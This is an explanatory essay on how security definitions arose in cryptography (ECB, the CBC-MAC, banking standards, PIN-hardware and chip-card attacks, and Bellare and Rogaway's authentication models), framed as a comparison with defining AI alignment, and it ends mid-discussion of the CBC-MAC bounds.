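# How deployment shaped security definitions in cryptography, and whether AI deployment is doing the same for alignment

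## What is a security definition, and who might want one?

Cryptography is the design of methods for communicating and computing when somebody hostile is listening or interfering. For most of its history, the field had no exact account of what made such a method secure. A designer published a cipher, other people tried to break it, and if they kept failing, people came to trust it. In the early 1980s, a few theorists began to write security definitions, which are precise statements of what an adversary may do and what counts as success. These definitions had little effect on banks and computer networks at first. During the 1990s, as commerce moved onto the Internet, engineers began to favor some designs because theorists could prove things about them.

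AI developers also lack an accepted formal definition of their goal, alignment, which is the property that an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. Customers, regulators and insurers still have to decide how far to rely on these systems. Cryptography got its definitions late and then used them, so it matters how much of that was due to people who had something to deploy.

### Encrypting one block at a time

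Around 1990 the most popular cipher was the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. It is a block cipher that uses a 56-bit key to turn one 64-bit block of data into another, and anyone with the key can reverse the step. Cryptographers call a cipher like this a primitive. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, points out that a primitive alone solves no problem people actually have. A 64-bit block holds eight characters, for example, and few people want to send exactly that many. A designer has to use the primitive to build a scheme, which is a set of algorithms that does a whole task, such as encrypting a message of any length.

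The simplest such scheme is electronic codebook mode, or ECB. The sender cuts the message into blocks, encrypts each block separately under the same key, and sends the results in order. Bellare and Rogaway's lecture-notes chapter *Symmetric Encryption* illustrates the weakness of ECB with an investor who keeps sending orders to a broker, one block per order, all zeros for "buy" and all ones for "sell". An eavesdropper cannot decrypt the orders, but she can see which ones match, because the same block always encrypts to the same result under a given key. If she learns what one order was, perhaps by watching the market, she knows all of them.

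The leak comes from how the scheme uses the cipher, not from a break in the cipher itself, so a stronger cipher would leak in the same way. The mistake has lasted. NIST, the US standards agency, listed ECB in a publication as one of five modes for keeping data confidential. NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A* (2022) describes the use of ECB on confidential information as a severe vulnerability, and NIST has since decided to limit its approval to cases that other NIST documents specifically allow.

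ECB is clearly bad, but it is surprisingly hard to say what it should have achieved. Requiring only that the adversary cannot find the key is too weak, because ECB with a good cipher passes that test, and so does a "scheme" that sends the message in the clear. Requiring that she cannot recover the whole message is also too weak, because a scheme could pass and still reveal the first order in a list or the number of "buy" orders. Requiring that she know nothing at all about the message is too strong, because she may have known a good deal about it before anyone encrypted it.

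Cryptographers got around this with a kind of game. The adversary, which may be any program, chooses two messages of equal length, call them left and right. Someone encrypts one of them under a secret key and hands over the ciphertext, and the adversary guesses which message it was. Its advantage is a number that measures how well it does:

advantage = Pr[it answers "left" when left was encrypted] − Pr[it answers "left" when right was encrypted]

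An adversary that guesses blindly has advantage 0, and one that is always right has advantage 1. Against ECB, the adversary chooses a left message that repeats one block and a right message with two different blocks. It answers "left" if the two ciphertext blocks match. They always match when the left message was encrypted and never match when the right one was, so the advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible score for a scheme, no matter how strong DES is.

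One adversary with modest resources and a high advantage is enough, then, to show that a scheme is insecure. Calling a scheme secure is a much stronger claim, because the advantage must be small for *every* adversary with practical resources, as Bellare says in his lecture slides. The definition also rules out codes as people usually picture them, in which the same message always produces the same ciphertext, because an adversary who sees several ciphertexts can spot repeats. So a secure scheme must mix something fresh into each encryption, such as random bits or a counter.

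### Define, construct, reduce

This way of working goes back to two graduate students, Goldwasser and Micali. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), they wanted to let people play a fair game of cards over the telephone, which was hardly a commercial application. The game would not be fair if the encryption revealed even the suit of a card.

The public-key systems of the time rested on functions such as RSA, which anyone can compute but only the owner of a secret can undo. Goldwasser and Micali compared encrypting with such a function to covering one's face with a handkerchief. Close relatives will still recognise the person, and strangers can still see height and hair colour. They also argued that no fixed public function could hide everything about a message. With a fixed function, whether the encryption of a message is an even number is a fact about that message,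 and anyone holding the ciphertext can check it. This fact is trivial, but a definition that allowed trivial facts to leak would have to specify which facts count as trivial.

So they began with a definition. Suppose that some yes-or-no fact about the message is true with probability *p*, where *p* is at least one half. Without any skill, an adversary can always say "yes" and be right with probability *p*. Goldwasser and Micali gave the adversary an advantage of ε if the ciphertext lets it guess correctly with probability greater than *p* + ε. They called a system ε-secure if no adversary has that advantage for any easily computed fact. (The left-or-right game above is a later way of capturing much the same idea.)

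Next they constructed a scheme that met the definition. The receiver multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product *n*. The sender encrypts one bit at a time. For one value of the bit, the sender picks a random perfect square in arithmetic modulo *n*, and for the other, a random number that looks as if it might be a square but isn't. The receiver can quickly tell the two apart using the primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to do so without them, and the problem was already in Gauss's textbook of 1801. Because the sender chooses at random, each bit has a huge number of possible encryptions. The scheme is inefficient, though, since each encrypted bit is a number as long as *n*.

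The last step was a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) state that any threat to the scheme yields an efficient algorithm for telling squares from non-squares modulo *n*. Bellare explains the idea in terms of software. If someone has a program that breaks the scheme, the reduction is a simple wrapper that turns it into a program that solves the hard problem. Anyone who believes that no program can solve the hard problem must therefore conclude that no program can break the scheme.

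Definition, construction and reduction together came to be known as provable security. Bellare finds the name a little misleading, and with reason. The central step is writing the definition, which involves no proof. The proof that follows depends on the underlying problem being hard, which nobody has shown. The method replaces doubt about a new scheme, which few people have examined, with doubt about an old problem that many have studied.

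*On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2004) dates the arrival of definitions to this work, though Rogaway admits in a footnote that this is a simplification. Blum and Micali, and separately Yao, were doing something similar at almost the same time for the problem of generating random-looking bits. Earlier practice was still different. *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (Rogaway, 2012) describes it as a loop in which designers proposed a scheme, waited for an attack, patched the scheme, and waited again. This loop gave designers no criterion for stopping.

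### Theory and practice around 1990

For roughly a decade the new method had almost no effect on the systems people used. The best-known accounts of why come from Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway, who studied together at MIT, went to work at IBM, and then led an effort to bring theory and practice together. They have an interest in making the gap look wide, but they also knew both sides firsthand.

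Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, remembers MIT cryptography in the 1980s as a branch of theoretical computer science in which "Philosophy and beauty had primacy over utility". One paper of the period was titled "How to Play ANY Mental Game". MIT had also produced Kerberos, a service that lets users and machines on a network establish who they are talking to, but no MIT cryptographer had helped design it, and Rogaway first heard of it from colleagues at IBM. When he looked for an explanation, he found, among other things, a play in four acts. In it, a developer called Athena keeps proposing protocols and her colleague Euripides keeps breaking them, until he has no more complaints. The play, written in 1988, presents this old loop of proposing and breaking as a model of how to design a protocol.

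Practitioners built most things from block ciphers such as DES, while theorists preferred primitives from number theory. Rogaway learned as a student that DES had no foundation and that anything built on it would have none either. Bellare reports that the theory left out every scheme based on a block cipher, including the CBC-MAC, a widely used standard for detecting altered messages. Sometimes the two groups worked in opposite directions. Theorists studied how to build something like a block cipher from a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse, while the makers of UNIX built the one-way function they needed from a block cipher.

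The language of the theorems was a further obstacle. A typical theorem concerned a scheme with an adjustable size *n*, usually the key length. It stated that any adversary whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* has only a "negligible" advantage, one that eventually drops below 1/*n*^*c* for every *c*. DES has no adjustable *n*, so trying all 2^56 keys takes a fixed number of steps, which theorists counted as fast however large the number. By that standard, taken literally, DES was broken from the day it appeared. Engineers wanted to know how many cycles of computation a scheme could withstand and how long the key should be. Theorists could correctly reply that such figures were recoverable from their proofs, but engineers would have had to work them out themselves.

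Theory and practice were never completely separate. Bellare credits Claus Schnorr with attending to exact figures from the start, and Luby and Rackoff had studied the internal structure that DES is built on. Still, by Rogaway's 2004 account, theorists and practitioners went to different conferences and neither group thought the other had much to say. The two sides moved closer in the 1990s, chiefly through concrete security, which gives results in explicit numbers, and the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as perfectly random in proofs.

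### What a deployer may want

People who depended on cryptography may not always have wanted definitions of security, because "wanting security" can mean several things.

Most deployers want security in a general sense, meaning no fraud, leaks or embarrassment. A bank can pursue this with longer keys, locked hardware, a reputable supplier, penetration testers or insurance. These measures may all be sensible, but none requires anyone to write down what the adversary is allowed to do.

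Some deployers want a scheme that can be analysed. Given two schemes of similar speed, an engineer may well choose the one whose security follows from that of a familiar primitive, since that leaves less to worry about. In 1999 Bellare wrote that standards bodies and implementers had begun to treat provable security as an attribute of a proposed scheme. Such deployers can benefit from a definition even if they don't read it, and may accept whichever one the theorists happened to use.

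Demand for a stated definition is narrower and comes mainly from people who must build on somebody else's work and need to know exactly what they can rely on. An engineer who needs an encryption scheme, for example, tells the supplier far more by naming the attack it must resist than by asking for "strong encryption."

People who shared a key had wanted both secrecy and protection against tampering for decades before the first definition of the combined goal, authenticated encryption, appeared around 2000. There are several ways to combine the two, and some are insecure, but according to Rogaway, nobody had noticed that the combination needed a definition. Secrecy and authentication each had one already, and it seemed obvious that one simply did both.

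Shortly afterwards, the US National Security Agency proposed its own scheme for the task. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and Donescu, Gligor and Wagner broke it independently. Rogaway thinks the scheme failed because the agency's designers hadn't understood the definition. He is guessing as an outsider, but it is hard to argue that the NSA didn't care about security or couldn't afford good people.

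Rogaway says a definition needs "a market", meaning a community that will use it. That community can consist entirely of researchers, as it did for telephone poker, so a definition can arise without deployment. Yet he also thinks authenticated encryption could have had its definition ten or even twenty years sooner if theorists had looked at what practitioners were already trying to do and recognised the need for one.

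Two questions follow. When did the use of cryptography lead people to define security, and when did it not? Are the people who now buy, regulate and insure AI systems asking for anything that would lead someone to define alignment, or only for systems that cause no trouble?

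## What did banks ask of cryptography before the web?

Banks are a good test of whether heavy use of cryptography leads people to define security. They had a great deal of money at stake, they relied on encryption long before the web existed, and they wrote detailed standards for it. The foreword material of ANSI's *Financial Institution Key Management (Wholesale)* (1985), a standard better known by its number, X9.17, puts the sums that financial institutions were moving electronically in the trillions of dollars. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute. The American Bankers Association published its banking standards.)

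### Transfers, PINs and keys

In wholesale banking, which is business between institutions, the main worry was that somebody would alter a payment message on the way. The National Bureau of Standards' *Computer Data Authentication* (1985) gives the example of $1,000 changed to $3,000, and points out that encrypting the message does not remove the danger. In retail banking, which serves the public, the secret was the PIN that a customer typed into a cash machine. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values, so it is safe only if nobody gets many guesses. In both kinds of business, two institutions also had to share secret keys before they could protect anything.

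The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, issued DES as a federal standard in January 1977. According to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, ANSI approved DES for private companies in 1981, and banking groups within ANSI then developed standards based on it. X9.9 was the standard for authenticating wholesale messages. Its first version dates from April 1982, though some papers give 1981, and ANSI revised it in August 1986.

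X9.17 covered how to generate, deliver, store and destroy keys. Its foreword explained why by comparing DES to a vault's combination lock. Anyone may know how the lock works, so security depends on the combination. Some keys protected messages and others only encrypted keys for delivery, so couriers had to carry just a few keys and machines could send the rest. When people handled a key, two of them each held a component that revealed nothing about it, and only the equipment combined the components. The standard also set rules for alarms, audits and locked rooms.

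All this is careful work, though ANSI warned that following the techniques "in no way guarantees" a secure implementation. The membership lists of the groups that did the work include banks, card companies, equipment makers, the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the National Security Agency, but no universities.

### What the standards specified

The algorithm in X9.9 is the CBC-MAC, one of the schemes that theorists had left alone. It produces a message authentication code, or MAC, a short tag that the sender attaches to a message and the receiver checks with the same secret key. The National Bureau of Standards adopted the same computation for federal agencies. The sender cuts the message into 64-bit blocks D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, filling up the last one with zeros if necessary, and then computes:

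O₁ = E(D₁)

O₂ = E(D₂ ⊕ O₁)

…

Oₙ = E(Dₙ ⊕ Oₙ₋₁)

Here E is DES under the shared key, and ⊕ is XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so XORing the same string twice cancels it. The tag is the last output, Oₙ, or the first part of it. Banks usually kept 32 of the 64 bits. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ.

Anyone could build this from the standard, but what it was supposed to achieve is less clear. The National Bureau of Standards asserted that an adversary without the key could not alter data and produce a correct tag for it. That is a reasonable goal, but the bureau presented it as a known fact about the algorithm and gave no argument for it.

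ISO's *Banking* (1990), the international counterpart of X9.9, came closer to a definition. ISO assumed an attacker who has any number of messages with their correct tags, all made under one key. A modern cryptographer would approve of this generous assumption. But ISO measured security by the length of the tag and the computing power needed to find the key. A thief who can forge a single payment doesn't need the key, so ISO was wrong to treat finding it as the measure of a successful attack.

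The approval process did not fill the gap. ISO required a new algorithm to be "sufficiently secure to serve its stated purpose", and a companion standard, ISO (1987), recorded that DES had been approved as meeting the requirements. In the United States, the National Bureau of Standards remotely tested devices for conformance to X9.9 and its federal equivalent, as its *Message Authentication Code (MAC) Validation System* describes. Such tests can show that a device computes the CBC-MAC correctly, but not that the CBC-MAC is secure.

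### Forging a tag

Suppose a bank sends a message M that is one block long, with the full 64-bit output as its tag, T. Then T = E(M). An eavesdropper who sees both can write down a message of two blocks, M followed by M ⊕ T. When the receiver checks it, the first step gives E(M), which is T. The second step gives

E((M ⊕ T) ⊕ T) = E(M) = T

So the tag of the new message is T again. The eavesdropper has produced a valid tag for a message that nobody sent, without learning the key or finding any weakness in DES. The attack also works on longer messages. Given two messages and their tags, she can XOR the first tag into the first block of the second message, append the result to the first message, and reuse the second tag for the whole.

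In *CBC MACs for Arbitrary-Length Messages*, Black and Rogaway define forgery using an adversary that can request the correct tags of any messages it chooses. It forges if it then produces a correct tag for a message it never asked about, and its advantage is the probability that it does so. The adversary above requests only the tag of M and then forges every time, so its advantage is 1.

Under this definition, a forgery of any new message counts, whatever the message's length and whether or not it makes sense. Someone checking the CBC-MAC against the definition therefore has to compare messages of different lengths, starting with one block against two. ISO's measure gives no reason to make that comparison, since the forgery reveals nothing about the key.

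The zeros at the end of a message cause a second problem. The bureau's worked example has a text of 28 characters, "7654321 Now is the time for ", including the final space, and needs four zero bytes to fill its last block. Adding one zero byte to the text itself produces the same blocks and therefore the same tag. By the definition that is a forgery, and it works even with a 32-bit tag. It would hardly matter in a telex, but it might in binary data, where a final zero can mean something. IBM's *ANSI X9.9 MAC* describes the same zero padding for binary data in IBM's cryptographic hardware.

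The two-block forgery in its textbook form probably posed little danger to banks. With a 32-bit tag, the eavesdropper sees only half of T and can't work out M ⊕ T. If the message is text, the forgery is also harder because each character's eight bits begin with a zero, and M ⊕ T would fit that pattern only about once in 256 times. These protections were largely accidental. ISO/IEC (1989), a general standard for the CBC-MAC, advised that a longer tag gives greater protection, assuming an adequately strong algorithm, but the longest tag gives the least protection against this forgery.

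Engineers noticed the problem with message lengths without a formal definition. Black and Rogaway call it well known, as do Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway (2000) in *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code*. An annex to the ISO/IEC standard even gave a remedy, which was to encrypt the final output again under a second key. But engineers had no way to tell good remedies from bad ones. For example, adding the message's length as a final block sounds sensible, but Bellare and colleagues show that an adversary who has seen three suitable tags can still forge one. Putting the length at the front does work. An early version of their own paper recommended another remedy, which Petrank and Rackoff pointed out did not work. With an agreed definition, such disagreements can at least be settled.

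Bellare and colleagues remark that one would expect a large body of research on a scheme in such wide commercial use, but there was very little. In 1994, twelve years after the first X9.9, they proved that the CBC-MAC is secure for messages of one fixed length. Until then, it seemed entirely possible that the scheme was worthless even with a perfect block cipher. By 1988, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest had published a definition of security for digital signatures, which Bellare and colleagues later adapted for MACs. ISO still measured security by the difficulty of finding the key when it revised its banking standard in 1990.

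### Asking the PIN hardware the wrong questions

Banks protected PINs with hardware security modules, tamper-resistant boxes that hold the keys and carry out commands from the bank's computers. A computer can send a command to check a customer's PIN, and the module returns yes or no without revealing the keys. Around 2000, Mike Bond and other researchers at Cambridge began to ask what a dishonest employee could learn by sending legitimate commands in ways the designers had not expected.

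One attack exploited the way many banks derived PINs. The module encrypted the account number and took four digits of the result. These digits were hexadecimal (0 to 9, then A to F), so the module used a "decimalisation table" to convert them to ordinary ones. Usually 0 to 9 stayed the same and A to F became 0 to 5. The attack was possible because whoever sent the command could also supply the table.

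The employee could send a table that turns 7 into 1 and everything else into 0, then try the PIN 0000. If the module accepts it, the customer's real PIN contains no 7. An ordinary wrong guess rules out one PIN in 10,000, but this test rules out a large share of them whether it succeeds or fails. Bond and Zieliński (2003), in *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking*, adapted the tables and guesses as they went and needed 15 guesses on average, instead of the 5,000 the designers had intended. They estimated that an attacker could collect about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 by ordinary guessing. At a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, the attacker could take £2.1 million instead of £7,200. Fraud by bank employees had "just got easier", according to The Register's *How to get an ATM PIN in 15 guesses* (2003).

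A security definition for the module might let an adversary send any commands with any inputs, and require that it learn no more about a PIN than the same number of honest guesses would reveal. The adversary would then also control the table, which banking standards treated as a harmless setting. Researchers suggested keeping the table secret and preventing changes to it, but this meant modifying the modules of every institution involved, and for years researchers published few other countermeasures.

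*Using Low-cost Cryptographic Hardware to "Rob a Bank"* (Clayton, 2002) presented a related attack that recovered keys from the IBM 4758, a module with strong physical protection, without opening it. Trying every DES key at 33 million keys a second would take 69 years. Bond instead had the module create many keys and a test value under each, so that the attacker could search for all of them at once and stop at the first match. With about 65,000 keys, the expected search falls to roughly 2⁴⁰ attempts, or about nine hours on Clayton's figures. The attacker could then use the recovered key to make the module export more valuable ones. IBM issued corrected software.

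### Chip cards

Payment cards with chips repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Europay, Mastercard and Visa published the first specifications, known as EMV, in the mid-1990s, and hundreds of millions of cards were in use before cryptographers formally analysed the protocols. *Chip and PIN is Broken* (Murdoch et al., 2010) showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. A small device between the card and the terminal sent the terminal a message that the PIN was correct, while the card proceeded as though the customer had signed. Each side's record matched what it had received, but the protocol did not reliably compare the two records.

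Soon after, in *On the Joint Security of Encryption and Signature in EMV*, Degabriele, Lehmann, Paterson and colleagues (2012) formally studied cards that use a single RSA key both to decrypt PINs and to sign transactions. They gave a theoretical attack in which the card's reactions to badly formed encrypted PINs help an attacker forge a signature. As with authenticated encryption, the problem came from combining two tasks that people had considered separately. The paper also includes a proof that the elliptic-curve algorithms then under consideration for the next version of EMV could safely share a key.

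By then the card industry had begun to ask for outside comment earlier. In November 2012 it published a draft protocol for setting up a secure channel between card and terminal. In *An Analysis of the EMV Channel Establishment Protocol*, Brzuska, Smart, Warinschi and Watson (2013) recommended small changes and proved that the amended version met its goals. They wrote new definitions because existing ones did not fit the protocol. Deployment did lead to a definition here, but nearly twenty years after the first EMV specifications.

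### Did banks need definitions?

A banker could fairly reply that the system worked. A bank can tolerate some forgeries as long as it can afford the losses, and cryptography is only one way to limit them. Wholesale banking supports this reply quite well. The parties knew each other and had contracts. A blind guess at a 32-bit tag had about one chance in four billion of being right, and each failure left a trace because ISO required a visible mark in the tag of any message that failed the check. ISO also stated plainly that its standard gave no protection against fraud by the sender or receiver, because both hold the key, so banks had to handle that risk by other means anyway.

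Even the chip-card attack did limited damage when criminals used it. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud, Naccache and colleagues, 2015) examines a French case in which a gang altered about 40 stolen cards, made some 7,000 transactions and took less than €600,000, a small sum for a payment network.

The reply is weaker for PINs. A withdrawal limit caps the loss on each card, which works as long as thieves get cards one at a time, but the decimalisation attack would have given them thousands of PINs. Tamper-resistant hardware did not help, because the module was executing valid commands. Limits and contracts also affect who pays, which may not be the bank. If its records show a correct PIN, a bank may conclude that the customer was careless or is lying, so a flaw in the protocol can cost the customer money without appearing in the bank's accounts as a security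 failure.

Banks used cryptography heavily but produced few security definitions, perhaps partly because they could limit their losses, insure against them or pass them on. Their standards committees mainly needed equipment from different makers to work together, and an exact algorithm was enough for that. The card networks did choose a scheme with a security proof for SET, their 1990s protocol for paying by card over the Internet, but theorists had such a scheme to offer by then.

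## How did theorists learn to analyse the schemes in use?

The scheme that the card networks chose for SET came out of a research programme that Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway started at IBM in the early 1990s and called practice-oriented provable security. They kept Goldwasser and Micali's method of definition, construction and reduction, but they applied it to problems engineers already had, built on primitives such as DES, and eventually stated their results in numbers engineers could use.

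### Two hats at IBM

Rogaway went from MIT to IBM expecting to spend two or three years bringing theory to "crypto-illiterate practitioners". He had in mind ideas like secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data. In his plan, theorists would supply the ideas, engineers would refine them, and companies like IBM would sell the products. He later called the plan naive and arrogant. Nobody at IBM was doing anything like it, and the practitioners were working on problems he and Bellare had never heard of.

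Some of their colleagues did know both theory and practice, but kept them separate by, in Bellare and Rogaway's phrase, wearing two hats. They wrote nice papers for theory conferences, then relied on intuition when they had to design, attack or repair a real system. Rogaway's main complaint was that in practical work they stopped stating a problem precisely before trying to solve it. If he remembers correctly, a company could have products that needed definitions and employ people able to write them, and still get none.

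The first questions he received were about Kerberos, a protocol for two parties who each share a key with a central server but not with each other. The three exchange six messages, after which the two parties should hold a session key, a short-lived key for a single conversation. The design is based on a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978. Bellare and Rogaway recount in *Provably Secure Session Key Distribution* that Needham and Schroeder ended their paper with a warning that such protocols were prone to "extremely subtle errors". Denning and Sacco then found one in Needham and Schroeder's own protocol, which failed if an adversary got hold of an old session key.

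Bellare and Rogaway read every paper on Kerberos they could find, and none defined its goal. Rogaway decided that IBM and its partners were spending a great deal of money on something without a foundation. On a visit to MIT he said so to Jeff Schiller, one of the leading people behind Kerberos, and added that encryption was the wrong tool for establishing who somebody is. Rogaway remembers being cordial, but Schiller apparently rang Micali, Rogaway's teacher, to ask what kind of lunatic he had trained. Successful decryption doesn't prove who wrote a message, though the designers of Kerberos had implicitly assumed that it did. For example, an encryption scheme can hide messages well by XORing them with a random-looking string, but if an adversary flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the message flips, and the recipient decrypts the altered message without noticing.

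Another group of academics was already studying such protocols. Few belonged to the cryptographic community Rogaway knew, and most did not call themselves cryptographers. Their most popular tool was a logic by Burrows, Abadi and Needham, used to work out what each participant has grounds to believe as messages arrive. It helped people find errors in various protocols, but it treats encryption as an ideal black box. Bellare and Rogaway objected that a protocol could pass this test and still be plainly insecure with actual encryption. By then the problem had users, money and a research literature, but no definition that covered the cryptography.

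Bellare and Rogaway found Kerberos too complicated to analyse first. Ray Bird and his colleagues at IBM had just published a simpler protocol for two parties who already share a key and want to be sure they are talking to each other.

### Knowing who is at the other end

Even this problem is harder than it looks. Suppose a machine proves its identity by answering a random challenge R with a tag f(R), where f depends on the shared key. Eve contacts Alice and claims to be Bob, and Alice challenges her with R. Eve can't compute f(R), but she can open a second session with Alice and present R as a challenge of her own. She then copies Alice's answer back into the first session, and Alice accepts her as Bob.

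Bird and his colleagues called this general type of attack an interleaving attack. They broke existing protocols with such attacks and proposed a protocol that withstood all the interleaving attacks they considered. Bellare and Rogaway argued in *Entity Authentication and Key Distribution* (1993) that a list of attacks can't serve as a definition, because it is easy to construct an insecure protocol that survives everything on the list. They began instead with a model of what an adversary can do.

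In the model, honest parties have no direct line to each other. Every message goes to the adversary, which can deliver, alter, delay, repeat or drop it. Each party exists in an unlimited number of copies, one for every session it might take part in, and the adversary can start as many sessions as it likes. It acts through a small set of queries:

- Send delivers a message of the adversary's choice to one copy of a party. The adversary sees the reply and learns whether that copy has accepted its partner as genuine.
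- Reveal gives the adversary the session key that one copy holds. Session keys sometimes leak, and a leak should damage only the session in question.
- Corrupt gives the adversary everything that a party knows, including its long-term key. Bellare and Rogaway added this query in 1995, when they returned to the three-party setting of Kerberos. It also lets the adversary replace the long-term key with one of its own choice.
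- Test comes once, at the end. The adversary names a session, and a coin toss decides whether it receives the real session key or a random string. It has to guess which.

With an adversary this powerful, Alice never really talks to Bob, so it is not obvious what successful authentication could mean. Bellare and Rogaway reasoned that an adversary that passes along every message unaltered has only acted as a wire and has done no harm. They therefore defined a protocol as secure if parties accept a partner only when the adversary has relayed the messages this way.

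To make this exact, they compared two copies' records of their conversations. The conversations match if each message that one copy sent reached the other unaltered and in the right order. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so the definition makes an exception for that message. In a secure protocol, both copies must accept if their conversations match, and the probability that any copy accepts without a matching partner must be negligible. The protocol that Eve exploited fails the second condition, because Alice accepts "Bob" when no copy of Bob has taken part.

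An adversary could win the Test game trivially by revealing a session key, at either end, and then asking to be tested on it. The model therefore allows Test only on a fresh session. A session is fresh if the copy has accepted and the adversary has revealed neither that copy's key nor its partner's. The 1993 paper used matching conversations to identify partners, and the 1995 paper used a separate partner function. The adversary's advantage is the amount by which its probability of guessing correctly exceeds one half. Bellare and Rogaway credit the theorist Oded Goldreich with suggesting this way of defining key secrecy.

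They then gave a three-message protocol. Alice sends a random challenge. Bob replies with his own challenge and a tag on both names and both challenges. Alice answers with a tag on her name and Bob's challenge. Because the tags cover names and fresh challenges, an adversary gains nothing by copying them between sessions. If the function that computes the tags were perfectly random, an adversary that sends T messages would succeed with probability at most T²/2ᵏ, where *k* is the length of the challenges and tags. For *k* = 64 and a million messages, that is about one chance in 18 million. But the theorem states only that the probability is negligible, so an engineer who wanted the figure had to find it in the proof.

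In another version, both parties also use a second shared key to compute a session key from Bob's challenge, which requires no extra messages. Bellare and Rogaway observed that their protocols were simpler than earlier ones and attributed this to the definition. Designers without a clear goal had added features that did nothing for security, which knowing the goal makes it possible to leave out.

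The definition also rejected some protocols that people had considered secure. For example, a protocol might use the new session key to compute the tag on its last message. The adversary can then check the string it receives from Test against that tag and learn whether it has the real key. Bellare and Rogaway defended this strictness because they wanted a session key to be as safe, for any later purpose, as one that a trusted person had delivered by hand. They allowed that a weaker definition might suit a deployer who knew exactly how the key would be used.

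The model took years to catch on. Rogaway recalls that the problem seemed alien to theorists and the definitions to practitioners. Researchers have since used the model to analyse or refine Kerberos, SSH and TLS. Bellare, Pointcheval and Rogaway extended it to password-based protocols, which had attracted interest because attackers so often get into systems by guessing passwords.

### Treating DES as a random function

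Message authentication looked like a solved problem to both theorists and practitioners. Theorists could build a MAC from any one-way function, but only through a long chain of constructions that Rogaway calls "ludicrously inefficient". Practitioners had the CBC-MAC, but nobody had proved it secure, and at first Bellare and Rogaway thought that nobody could. By theorists' usual standard, any cipher of fixed size counted as broken, so a proof could not base the CBC-MAC's security on that of DES.

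Theorists soon realised that all of this was true but did not matter, because a definition can assign a number to each adversary instead of sorting ciphers into secure and insecure ones. People can then decide which adversaries they are worried about.

The number comes from another guessing game. The adversary faces a closed box that contains either DES under a secret key or a random permutation. A random permutation is like an enormous table that pairs each of the 2⁶⁴ possible input blocks with a different output block, chosen at random. The adversary submits inputs, sees the outputs, and guesses what is in the box:

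advantage = Pr[it answers "DES" when the box holds DES] − Pr[it answers "DES" when the box holds a random permutation]

One adversary collects two or three outputs, tries all 2⁵⁶ keys, and answers "DES" if some key is consistent with those outputs. Its advantage is almost 1. If it has time for only 2³⁶ keys, its advantage falls to about 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million. The attack that made DES insecure in theory still works, but its advantage is now measured against the computation it needs. A cipher is a good pseudorandom permutation if every realistic adversary has a small advantage.

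A close variant puts a random function in the box, and a random function's outputs may repeat. DES never gives the same output for two different inputs, so an adversary that collects several billion outputs and sees no repeats has good evidence that the box holds DES. With far fewer outputs, the difference between the two variants hardly matters. Bellare describes the 1994 work on the CBC-MAC in terms of random functions, while Rogaway's later account uses permutations.

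Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali had already invented pseudorandom functions in the 1980s, and Luby and Rackoff had suggested looking at DES in this way. Bellare and Rogaway, with Joe Kilian, removed the adjustable size from the definition and used ordinary block ciphers as the starting point for reductions. In *Research and teaching*, Rogaway (2014) describes this as reversing the conventional view of minimalism. Theorists had wanted to assume as little as possible, which usually meant assuming only a one-way function. The new proofs assumed considerably more, but about a primitive that people were using. They depend on the assumption that the block cipher is pseudorandom, which no one has proved for DES or any other practical block cipher.

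The definition also let people who built schemes tell cipher designers what they needed from a cipher. Bellare suggested that designers of new block ciphers should aim for pseudorandomness and that cryptanalysts should test existing ciphers for it. He thought the effort to develop AES, the successor to DES, supported this idea.

### Putting numbers into the theorem

The 1994 theorem by Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway shows how this works. An adversary sees the correct tags of *q* messages, each *m* blocks long, and then tries to forge a tag for a new message of the same length. The cipher has *n*-bit blocks. In the form that Rogaway gives, the theorem is:

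chance of forgery ≤ insecurity of the cipher + 2m²q²/2ⁿ

The insecurity of the cipher is the advantage, in the guessing game, of an adversary with about the same running time. (The 1994 version had a slightly larger second term, (3m²q² + 1)/2ⁿ.)

The reduction uses a program that forges CBC-MAC tags to play the guessing game. It runs the forger and computes each tag the forger requests by passing the blocks through the box. When the forger outputs a forgery, the reduction uses the box to check it, then answers "DES" if the forgery is correct and "random" if it isn't. If the box holds DES, the forger is attacking the real scheme, so the reduction answers "DES" exactly as often as the forger succeeds. If the box holds a random permutation, the forger can still succeed by luck, and the difficult part of the proof is showing that this happens with probability at most 2m²q²/2ⁿ.

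Tagging *q* messages of *m* blocks each sends *mq* values through the cipher. An adversary gets lucky if two unrelated values happen to coincide, because they may be able to use the match to forge a tag. There are roughly m²q²/2 pairs of values, and each pair coincides with probability about 1/2ⁿ, so the risk grows with the square of the amount of data.

Rogaway works out the case of a billion messages of one kilobyte each, protected with AES. AES has 128-bit blocks, so each message is 64 blocks, or 2⁶. A billion is about 2³⁰. The second term is then

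2 × (2⁶)² × (2³⁰)² / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁷³ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁵⁵

An adversary therefore gains at most a 2⁻⁵⁵ chance of forgery beyond whatever weakness AES has. The same sum for DES, with its 64-bit blocks, comes out very differently. Each message is now 128 blocks, or 2⁷, and the term is

2 × (2⁷)² × (2³⁰)² / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁵ / 2⁶⁴ = 2¹¹

A probability can't be greater than 1, so an upper limit of 2,048 rules out nothing.

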